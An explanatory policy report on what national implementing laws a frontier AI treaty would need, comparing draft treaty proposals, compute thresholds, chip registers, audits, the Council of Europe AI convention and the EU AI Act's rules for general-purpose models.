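# What national laws would need to contain for a frontier AI treaty to work

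## How a treaty duty becomes a duty on a company

A frontier AI treaty would be an agreement between states on the development of frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. No such treaty exists as of December 2026. A treaty would bind the states that agreed to it, called its parties, but not the companies that build the models. Companies are normally subject only to the national laws of the countries where they are based, have their computers or make sales. Each party would therefore need an implementing law, a national statute or regulation that imposes the treaty's duties on people and companies.

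Arms control already has this gap. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the worldwide ban on chemical weapons, has 193 member states and a verification system under international law. But it cannot compel a private company in San Francisco to submit its model evaluations for outside review, as the policy researcher Sofi (2026) points out in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*. This is true even of evaluations that test whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent.

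Companies have filled part of the gap with promises, which they can withdraw. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had promised to pause development if it could not show adequate safety measures before a model crossed a capability threshold. Sofi reports that it dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that one company's restraint does not work while competitors carry on. A state that regulates alone faces a similar problem, since developers and chips can move to other countries. This explains the interest in a treaty, but the content of the national laws also matters, because developers could still move to wherever the rules were loosest if the parties implemented the treaty unevenly.

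Under international law, a state must bring its domestic law into line with its treaty obligations but may choose how to do so. Lawyers call this an obligation of result. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the European Union, restates this rule in the explanatory report to its AI convention. Some constitutions let courts apply treaty clauses directly, without a statute, but that would rarely help here because a judge cannot fine a company under a clause that puts its duty on states and contains no penalty.

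### From a clause to a statute

A treaty might include the clause "Each party shall prohibit unreported training runs above X." Here X is an amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). X is a compute threshold, meaning the amount of training compute, or of chips, above which a legal duty begins. A legislature enacting this clause would still have most of the work to do.

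The legislature would first have to decide whom the prohibition covers. The obvious candidate is the developer, the company or body that trains the model. But a developer may rent its chips from a compute operator, a company that owns or rents out large numbers of AI chips, such as a cloud provider. If only developers had to report, the national authority (the government body that applies the implementing law and deals with the treaty organisation) would have nothing to compare their reports with. Requiring compute operators to report too would give it a second record of the same training run. An operator may know only how many chips a customer used and for how many weeks, so the statute would have to define the operator's report in those terms. The legislature would also have to decide how to treat universities and the state's own laboratories, for which the imaginary clause makes no exception.

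National laws can also leave gaps in where they apply. A developer might have its seat in state A, rent chips in state B and sell access to its model in state C. All three states are parties to the treaty and have made unreported training runs an offence, but A's law covers only runs on its soil, B's covers only companies with their seat in B, and C's covers models only once they go on sale. An unreported run in B would therefore break no law, and it would be over by the time C's law applied. State A could close the gap through nationality jurisdiction, a state's power to apply its law to what its own nationals or companies do abroad. State B could close it by covering every large computing site on its territory, whoever the customer is. A treaty that required neither would depend on one of them choosing to act, and it would invite jurisdiction shopping, in which a company places itself or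 an activity in a state because the law there is weaker or less strictly enforced.

Negotiators can write the size of X into the treaty as a number, such as 10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute is roughly the number of chips, times the useful operations each chip completes per second, times the seconds they run. At 10¹⁵ useful operations a second each, 30,000 chips would reach that threshold in about 39 days. Two national laws could both use this number but differ on which training counts toward it. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP on one long run and another 5 × 10²⁵ on later rounds of training that improve the same model. A law that counts everything that went into the model would require the developer to report, since the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the law counted each run separately, the developer would not have to report, because every run is below the threshold.

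The statute also needs to define "unreported". If the report is due thirty days before a run, the authority has time to ask questions or object before the model exists, which it cannot do if the report is due afterwards. It also matters who receives the report, because an office without engineers can hardly check it. The statute may also need to permit the authority to share the report with other treaty parties or the treaty organisation, because ordinary rules on commercial secrets could forbid this.

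The clause does not specify a penalty. Suppose a developer expects to gain G by keeping a run secret, faces a probability p of detection and would pay a fine F if caught. On a simple calculation, the fine deters only if p × F is greater than G. With a one-in-five chance of detection and a gain of $50 million, the fine would have to exceed $250 million. If the legislature set the maximum fine at $1 million, the developer could still expect to profit from breaking the law. An order to stop the run, a ban on releasing the model, or criminal liability for managers might be a better deterrent.

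Treaty drafters have two standard ways to narrow such choices. Minimum harmonisation sets a floor that every national law must meet and may exceed. If the treaty requires reports above 10²⁶ FLOP, a party may still require them from 10²⁵. Maximum harmonisation sets a rule that national law may neither weaken nor strengthen, so the threshold would be 10²⁶ everywhere. Which approach suits AI is disputed, particularly in the European Union. Neither helps much where the treaty is vague. For example, if each party counts FLOP in its own way, a floor of 10²⁶ FLOP will differ in practice from one country to another.

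### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It covers the effects of AI systems on people's rights and on democratic institutions, not frontier AI specifically, and it contains no compute threshold, licence or duty to report a training run. It is still the nearest existing model of how states might write AI duties for one another, and it lets each state decide most of the content of its national law.

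The central obligation in the text that the Council of Europe (2024) adopted is in Article 1, which requires each party to "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures". The word "maintain" means a party may decide that its existing laws are enough. The Council of Europe's explanatory report describes a "margin of flexibility" and includes guidance, case law and industry agreements on self-regulation among the possible measures.

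Parties have even more discretion over companies. Each party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, Article 3 requires each party only to "address risks and impacts" and to declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, this duty is binding but does not necessarily require new legislation, and voluntary measures can count towards meeting it.

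The Dutch government's Treaty Database, in its entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, records three such declarations as of late October 2026. The European Union will apply the principles and obligations to private actors through its AI Act, a detailed statute with penalties. Norway has declared that it will apply them to private actors but has named no statute. Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures" without specifying them. The same article permits all three declarations, but only the EU's names a law in which a company could look up its duties.

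The hypothetical clause on training runs would mostly fall outside this convention. Article 3 excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A training run is part of developing such a system. The article also excludes national defence, and it does not require parties to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests.

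The Council of Europe's convention formally sets a minimum standard, and Article 22 lets any party grant wider protection. The minimum is low and rather soft. Article 16, for example, calls for testing before first use "where appropriate". The follow-up is also light. Each party must report within two years, and periodically after that, on what it has done, and a conference of the parties can make recommendations.

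This looseness is defensible for the harms the convention covers. If a welfare office in one country uses a biased algorithm, the people it harms mostly live there, and a neighbouring state can handle the same risk differently without weakening their protection. The drafters also had to accommodate very different legal systems, and they expected parties that start with light measures for the private sector to develop them over time. The looseness is harder to defend for frontier training, because developers can move the work to the state with the weakest rule while the risks spread well beyond it.

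The convention is also not yet in force. Signing expresses an intention to join, and a signatory becomes a party only when it ratifies. The Treaty Database lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) names the European Union, which ratified in May 2026, as the first party. In late October it was still the only one. The convention can enter into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, and a further wait of three months. Even if enough signatories had ratified in November, it could not have entered into force before 2027.

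### Diplomacy in late 2026

Some draft treaties contain much firmer duties than the principles governments have offered so far. The United States and China held talks on AI in September 2026 while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Trump and President Xi Jinping then agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

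The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had also discussed superintelligence, AI that would far surpass human abilities, but he did not define it. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said more specifically that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how that agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even a firm version would mainly affect armed forces, which a government can command without a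 statute on AI developers.

Britain's plan addresses companies more directly. The United Kingdom takes over the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The announcement leaves open whether the compact would be legally binding. So far, Burnham has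 asked companies to be transparent but has not placed them under a new duty.

The principle "quick to report incidents" would have to become a specific rule, and the same announcement includes an example of the kind needed. Under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government intends to pass, essential services would have to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours or risk a fine, and the law would also cover data centres. The bill deals with attacks on computer systems, not the behaviour of AI models, but it specifies who must report, what they must report and how fast, none of which the compact has specified so far.

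If any of these talks lead to a treaty, its negotiators will have to decide how much of that detail to fix themselves and what to leave to each state. They cannot write every national statute, and few parliaments would let them. It may matter a great deal if two parties measure the same training run differently, but little if one punishes a secret run in its criminal courts and the other through a regulator's fines, provided both penalties are severe.

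## What draft AI treaties would require of companies

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have proposed draft treaties with much of the detail that governments have so far avoided. Some specify thresholds in FLOP, deadlines in days and rules for inspectors. Most of their clauses address states, but they imply specific duties for developers and compute operators.

### Who would check the companies

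*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that states set up an International AI Organization to check the governments that regulate AI developers, rather than inspect the developers itself. It would certify whole jurisdictions, not firms or AI projects, against minimum standards. To earn a certificate, a state would need the required rules in its statutes and the capacity to enforce them reliably. Certified states would refuse AI products from uncertified ones, which would give states a reason to seek certification.

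The main reason for this design is secrecy. Anyone who examines a frontier developer closely will learn something about how it builds its models, and the developer's home state will not want international inspectors to pass that on to rivals. Under certification, the national authority examines the developer instead. A small state without the engineers to do this could ask the international organisation to monitor its firms, but it would still have to impose any penalties itself. The scheme covers only civilian AI, not systems that a state builds for its military or intelligence services.

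Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also starts from national regulators. An international agency would harmonise their rules and monitor them. It would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. A state without a certified regulatory regime could not import advanced AI chips.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes that a network of AI safety institutes, government bodies like Britain's AI Security Institute, evaluate models. The institutes could decide that a model was too dangerous to develop further, and the state concerned would have to ensure that development paused. An institute might get deep access only to models from its own country, so the others would need to accept its results.

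*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further, with a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, think that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would plausibly lead to human extinction. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition with its own technical body, and inspectors from both countries would work inside the facilities where companies train models.

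### Permission to train

Trager and colleagues sketch a system in which each certified state would issue three licences. The model licence would cover the development and release of any model above a threshold, for which they suggest 10²⁴ FLOP. Before training, the developer would tell the national authority how it planned to train the model and what data and hardware it would use. The developer or an outside assessor would evaluate the risks. The authority would need the technical means to check that the training run took place on the declared hardware. After release, the authority could still control access to the model and require protection against theft, unauthorised export and forbidden kinds of further training.

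The developer licence would apply to the company as a whole. It would be required above a training compute threshold, which the proposal does not specify. To obtain it, a company would have to show that its systems were secure, follow official guidance on sharing models and document its past compliance. A developer with a bad compliance record could therefore lose the right to train large models even if its next project looked harmless.

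The data-centre licence would apply to compute operators with more than about 1,000 data-centre-quality chips. A licensed operator could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer or for an unlicensed project. It would have to account for every such chip it bought from a manufacturer, protect frontier models from attackers, and report customers who trained frontier models or used them for high-risk purposes. An operator that broke these rules would face penalties and could lose its licence. The operator's reports would give the national authority its second record of a training run.

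The figures for models and data centres no longer fit together well. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, an operator with 900 chips would need no licence but could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 13 days. The developer would still need a model licence, but no operator would have to report the run. Trager and colleagues anticipated part of this problem, noting that it may be better to define data centres by total computing speed than by number of chips, and that a developer might split a run between several sites.

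MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for each run between 10²² and 10²⁴, rather than license companies. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. Before a run that needed approval began, the state would have to report it to the coalition's technical body, with all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the FLOP, so national law would have to make the developer hand these over. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would then have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying behaviour.

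To implement the draft treaty, an American statute would have to give legal force to a Chinese inspector's refusal to let an American company train a model in its own building, and a Chinese statute would have to do the same for American inspectors. Only states can use the draft's dispute procedure, so each legislature would also have to decide whether a company could appeal and to whom. The statutes would have to refer to whatever thresholds were in force rather than copy the draft's figures, because the head of the technical body could change them immediately if delay posed a security risk. Such a change would last thirty days at first, and longer if the United States and China both agreed.

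The same draft restricts research, because better methods could produce a dangerous model with less compute. The restrictions cover work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and the design of more efficient AI chips. States would have to prevent anyone in their jurisdiction from doing the banned research. The draft also forbids helping with it, including by funding, teaching or publishing it. In the United States, these bans would raise a First Amendment problem. Scher and colleagues point to American nuclear law, which since 1946 has treated some information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in the private sector. The courts have not settled whether the Constitution allows this. The government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, before the Supreme Court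 could rule.

Belfield would move toward requiring permission more gradually. Developers would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs. As systems became more capable, developers would also have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a run is acceptably safe. Eventually, regulators might have to approve each run in advance, as they already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments, and they could also decide whether a finished model was safe enough to release. A legislature could pass the notification duty now and add the rest later, which makes this the easiest of the four schemes to begin. It also means that two parties could both claim to follow the scheme while one required a short notice and the other a full safety case.

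### Registers of chips

The most exact duties in these proposals concern hardware. MIRI's draft would require any cluster of AI chips with more computing speed than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a facility that the state had declared to the technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to universities and medium-sized companies as well as frontier developers.

Each state would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find these clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register would give the location, type and number of the chips, their connections and, where available, their serial numbers. The state would have to update it at least every 90 days. Anyone moving AI chips would need approval, and the state would have to give at least 14 days' notice. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body certified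 its destruction.

To meet that first deadline, a government would need a law already in place that let it make owners report their chips and, in some cases, move them. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to install their chips in a bigger centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could use eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation.

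The limit of 16 units follows from the training thresholds. The authors calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore complete a training run that needed approval, but would struggle to complete a banned one. The draft also counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections or work together on a task, so an owner could not avoid the limit by dividing a large cluster on paper.

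Scholefield and colleagues ask less of operators. Cloud providers would report how much compute their customers used and verify customers' identities, as banks already do under know-your-customer rules. States would also monitor sales and transfers of AI hardware. Under Belfield's proposal, the largest data centres would send auditors anonymised usage reports. He also describes testing randomly chosen chips by sending them mathematical challenges. A chip that does not return an answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The test shows the auditor whether a chip is in use without revealing what work it is doing.

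### Audits, inspections and penalties

Scholefield and colleagues would require any developer with a model above the threshold to undergo three audits. In the model audit, a public body such as a safety institute would test the model during development, with access to its inner workings. The security audit would examine how well the model and its code are protected. The governance audit would examine how the company manages risk and whether its staff take safety seriously. Accredited private firms could do the security and governance audits, which have established methods in other high-risk industries.

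The UK's AI safety institute said in 2024 that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe. A test may show that a model can do something dangerous, but testers cannot think of every danger in advance. An implementing law that made further training depend on a model audit would therefore have to say what happens when the result is unclear. Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement over who should bear the burden of proof. The policy researchers Miotti and Wasil would make developers provide positive evidence of safety, while the researcher Righetti assumes that governments will have to prove danger and wants tests convincing enough to do it. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would require the safety institutes to be convinced that the risk was acceptable, which puts most of the burden on the developer.

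MIRI's draft is the most specific on inspections. Facilities with registered clusters would accept continuous checks by inspectors, cameras or measurements of power use. If the technical body could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The coalition could call a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site, and the state would have to give access within 24 hours, so national law would need to let inspectors into a private building that quickly. But every challenge inspection needs consensus in an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services and on the inspectors at declared sites.

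All four proposals are vague about penalties. Trager and colleagues mention penalties and the loss of a licence, and they want new liability laws because people harmed by AI may struggle to establish a right to sue in American courts. Belfield says that developers and data centres could face sanctions according to their culpability. MIRI's draft requires proportionate and deterrent penalties for restricted research, but its articles on training and chips require states to prevent violations without specifying how to punish a company. Scholefield and colleagues leave enforcement to the states. Under any of these texts, a state could set a fine that a large developer would hardly notice and still argue that it had complied.

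The table sets out the duties that would reach companies and the main points that each proposal leaves blank.

| Duty | Trager and colleagues | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | For models, developers and data centres. Blank: the threshold for developers | No company licence; approval of each run from 10²² FLOP and a ban above 10²⁴ | No licence; development pauses if risk is unacceptable. Blank: the threshold | Possible approval of each run. Blank: when approval would replace notification |
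| Training report | From developers before training and from data centres about customers | Before training, with all code and data | From cloud providers. Blank: a developer's own report before training | From developers before training; later, usage reports from data centres |
| Chip register | Operators account for chips they buy; an international registry is optional | All clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, updated every 90 days | Reports of sales and purchases. Blank: the size of cluster covered | Registry of the most advanced chips |
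| Audit | Risk evaluation by the developer or a third party. Blank: who decides which | Review of code and data, then monitoring of the run | Separate audits of the model, security and governance | Risk assessments, data-centre audits and independent model tests |
| Inspection | By the national authority, or internationally on request. Blank: powers of entry | Continuous at declared sites; within 24 hours at suspected ones | Routine or at short notice. Blank: the notice period and who inspects | Possible later inspections by regulators |
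| Penalty | Penalties and loss of licence. Blank: amounts | For restricted research. Blank: amounts, and penalties for training and chip offences | Blank: left to states | Sanctions according to culpability. Blank: type and amount |

These schemes largely omit the reporting of serious incidents. Scholefield and colleagues want companies to report harm caused by AI, but they propose this as a preparatory step to build support for a treaty and do not list it among the treaty's provisions.

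### Why the thresholds differ

The compute thresholds in these and similar proposals run from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of 100,000. In their review, Scholefield and colleagues found the lowest, 10²¹, in a draft UN treaty by Miotti and Wasil. The campaign group PauseAI proposes 10²⁵. Belfield starts from 10²⁶, which he describes as the emerging standard in domestic rules. A draft by Tolga Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban them altogether above 2.5 × 10²⁵. The next table shows what these figures mean in practice, again for chips that each complete 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

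| Threshold | Proposal and consequence | Time to reach it with 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | Miotti and Wasil: regulation begins | 17 minutes |
| 10²² FLOP | Scher and colleagues: approval before training | 2.8 hours |
| 10²³ FLOP | Bilge: joint international laboratory only | 28 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Trager and colleagues: licence; Scher and colleagues: ban | 12 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | PauseAI: regulation begins | 116 days |
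| 10²⁶ FLOP | Belfield: extra scrutiny begins | 3.2 years |

The proposed thresholds disagree somewhat less than they appear to, because they trigger different requirements. At 10²⁴ FLOP, Trager and colleagues would require a developer to apply for a licence, while MIRI would forbid the run. A low threshold is easier to defend when it triggers a licence application than when it triggers a ban.

The proposals also disagree about how a threshold should change over time. Scher and colleagues want to stop models from reaching a dangerous level of ability. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. At that rate, a level of ability that took 10²⁴ FLOP in August 2023, when Trager and colleagues first published their proposal, would take about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP three years later. A threshold meant to catch the same ability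 would have to fall just as fast. Belfield says the threshold should instead rise from 10²⁶ FLOP so that it catches only the few largest systems. Both aims are reasonable, but two national laws that followed different ones could start with the same threshold and move further apart every year.

Scher and colleagues and Belfield also differ over how to act under uncertainty. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do from the compute used to train it. Scher and colleagues conclude that the limit should be low, since setting it too high could be an irreversible mistake. Their ban would cover new models smaller than many that already existed. They count between 50 and 100 models trained above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Belfield gives more weight to the burden on low-risk projects, and his approach would leave most developers alone.

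None of these figures comes from a measured link between compute and harm. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, closely resembles MIRI's proposal, which the book inspired. It describes its own numbers as guesses and suggests that such details might not belong in the treaty at all. Leaving the thresholds out seems sensible because they will need frequent revision. Miotti and Wasil propose a review at least once a year, and other researchers have suggested one every couple of months. But the treaty would still need to specify who changes the thresholds and how quickly national laws must follow, or companies in different countries would face different thresholds after the first revision.

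### The case against a treaty

Some critics reject AI treaties altogether. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) start from the premise that AI can greatly increase a state's power, and that this is why the United States, China and others are investing so heavily in it. If that is right, each government has a strong motive to cheat and good reason to suspect that its rival will. A country that enforced its own law honestly could hold back its companies while a competitor's continued in secret.

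*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the US and China. Much depends on how a government ranks the possible outcomes. If it would rather race ahead alone than see both sides stop, it will cheat whenever it can. If it thinks the race could end in disaster even for the winner, it will prefer restraint as long as the other side also holds back. Its main worry is then deception by the other side, which inspections can reduce. The second part, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that states can constrain frontier development in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits.

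Large training runs would probably be hard to hide, at least while they need thousands of specialised chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. They also acknowledge that better algorithms could let developers use fewer chips, so a treaty might be workable if states agreed to it soon, but would become less so each year. The plan by Trager and colleagues also exempts military AI, so a government that wanted AI for power could move the work into a defence programme. Scholefield and colleagues would ideally cover military models too, but that would make agreement harder.

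A Lawfare article also objects that AI disarmament is a nonstarter because countries would lose the cures, inventions and wealth that powerful systems could bring. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up benefits, cost industry money and surrender the American lead. They answer that people could keep using existing models, that the draft makes exceptions for areas such as medicine, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the loss. Readers who think the risk is far lower will not find this persuasive. The objection is much weaker against licensing, which lets companies train powerful models if they meet the conditions.

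Scher and colleagues also address the fear that a government could abuse powers to track chips and researchers. They argue that an unregulated race is worse, because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. They suggest narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards, but these would have to come largely from national law, and some countries would be more willing than others to enact them.

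Politics is the most immediate obstacle. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and they propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency between governments. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would go little further than that first stage, with the two countries exchanging technical best practices but not negotiating an arms-control-style deal. Even a modest treaty would need agencies to carry it out. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, both governments have agencies with partial responsibility for frontier AI, but neither has a settled system for governing it as a national-security technology. If the two presidents agreed that developers must report large training runs, each would first have to decide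 which agency should receive the reports.

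## The EU AI Act as one set of rules for 27 countries

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, is a single AI law for 27 countries. It puts duties directly on companies and covers frontier models, which makes it the strongest existing test of whether states can keep uniform AI rules. Uniformity is easier for the member states than it would be under a worldwide treaty, because they had shared a legislature, an executive and a court for decades before they passed the Act. Where member states have applied the Act unevenly, parties to a treaty without those institutions would probably do worse.

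### Regulations and directives

The EU makes most of its law in two forms. A regulation applies directly in every member state once the EU has adopted it, without a national statute. A directive sets a result and a deadline, and each state must then write the rules into its own law. A frontier AI treaty would work more like a directive, because it would oblige each state to achieve a result through its own laws.

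States often miss the deadlines in directives. In September 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, opened proceedings against states that were late with several directives. It sent letters to 18 countries, including France, Spain and Poland, over one set of electricity market rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). Even states that are on time may word a duty differently, so a company may have to read up to 27 versions of it.

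The AI Act is a regulation, so its definitions and thresholds are the same in every member state. It still requires some national measures, as Cullen International's *Only a few countries have designated AI Act enforcement authorities* (2025) points out. Each state must choose and pay for the bodies that do much of the work of inspecting products, hearing complaints and collecting fines.

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes the Act's enforcement system as a hybrid. The Commission alone, through its AI Office, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that sorts job applications. A treaty would be closer to the arrangement for most AI systems, in which the states share a text but not an enforcer.

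### What frontier developers must do

The duties on models begin when a developer (the Act's word is "provider") places a general-purpose model on the EU market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists downloads, cloud services and APIs, which let other software use the model, as ways of doing this. Using a model internally also counts if that use is essential to a service the company provides to others. The duties apply wherever the developer is based. Before placing a model on the market, a developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, who checks compliance, keeps copies of the documents and deals with the AI Office, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* sets out.

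The Act can bind Californian developers because they want European customers. But a developer that doesn't offer a model in Europe can train it without telling the Commission, and the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. A treaty meant to control training would have to attach its duties to the training run or the computing site rather than to the model's sale.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, as DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose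 AI models* (2025) explains.

The compute figure is cumulative, so a developer must add its training runs together. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how to classify a model for all 27 states. The Commission decides the classification, so member states cannot each count in their own way.

*Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the developer to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. A run on the 30,000 chips from the earlier example would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on its fourth day, and a developer that hadn't known this beforehand could wait until about day 18 to notify. In practice, a company reserves that many chips well in advance, which the legislators gave as a reason for early notice in a passage reproduced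 in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. The developer can carry on training without the Commission's permission, and needs nothing like the licence that Trager and colleagues propose.

A developer can contest the classification by sending arguments with its notice. It must show that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk, despite the amount of compute used to train it. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the classification stands.

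The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The developer may ask the Commission to reconsider six months after the designation, but only with new reasons, and must wait another six months after a refusal. The Commission must keep a public list of the models in the class. This seems a sensible response to the difficulty of predicting a model's abilities from compute, because developers must come forward when they meet the compute threshold, and evidence can then change the result in either direction.

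Developers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against attackers and report serious incidents. They must also evaluate each model by standardised, up-to-date methods before it first goes on the market. The evaluation includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded Issue 8* (2024) notes that a developer may do this testing itself or use outsiders. The developer may therefore be the only one who has examined the model when it is released.

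The Act states these duties broadly, and a voluntary code of practice supplies the detail. The code appeared on 10 July 2025. Three weeks later the Commission and the AI Board, a committee of member states, confirmed that developers could use it to show that they comply. According to Arendt's *AI Act*, the Commission may also approve a code by a legal act that gives it general validity across the EU.

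The code's chapter on safety and security asks developers to write a safety framework, assess risks, reduce them and publish the framework, in shortened form if necessary. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, found the same four elements in all nine frontier AI frameworks it compared, including six US state bills. That agreement makes them a plausible core for a treaty. Keeping the technical detail in a code makes it easier to update.

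### The Commission's powers

The Commission could not enforce the model duties for the first year after they took effect. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists the powers the Commission has had since 2 August 2026: demanding documents and information (Article 91), evaluating a model (Article 92), requiring corrective measures (Article 93) and imposing fines (Article 101). Corrective measures can include taking a model off the EU market.

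The AI Office can evaluate a model only if the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk at EU level. It must consult the AI Board first, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model through an API or to its source code. A Commission implementing regulation covers how it conducts evaluations and imposes fines.

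So far the Commission has mostly requested information. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies on 1 September. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on recent safety incidents, including how many there were and where the EU was affected.

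It is less clear that the Commission can check the answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In an open letter in November, The Future Society and other civil society groups complained that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results. A treaty organisation would need the same capacity, or national authorities that had it.

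### How evenly the states did their part

By 2 August 2025, each member state had to name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems once they are on sale. It also had to name at least one notifying authority, which approves the bodies that assess certain high-risk systems before sale. Each state had to choose one of its market surveillance authorities as its single point of contact. The Act requires states to give these authorities enough money, staff and equipment.

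Most states missed the deadline. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that a week beforehand, 21 of the 27 had not put an implementing bill before parliament, and 13 had not announced which authorities they would choose. The other 14 had public plans, but these included a Bulgarian plan written by a minor party and an unofficial German draft. A Commission official would say only that some states had sent in their choices (Kroet, 2025, *German government urged to start proper supervision of AI*). The number that had formally finished was probably well below 14.

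The causes Pinto describes were fairly ordinary: an argument over which French authorities should get which powers, a slow parliamentary process in Luxembourg and an early election in Germany. Such problems could make a government miss the Act's deadline even if it didn't oppose the Act, and they could also delay a treaty party that fully intended to comply.

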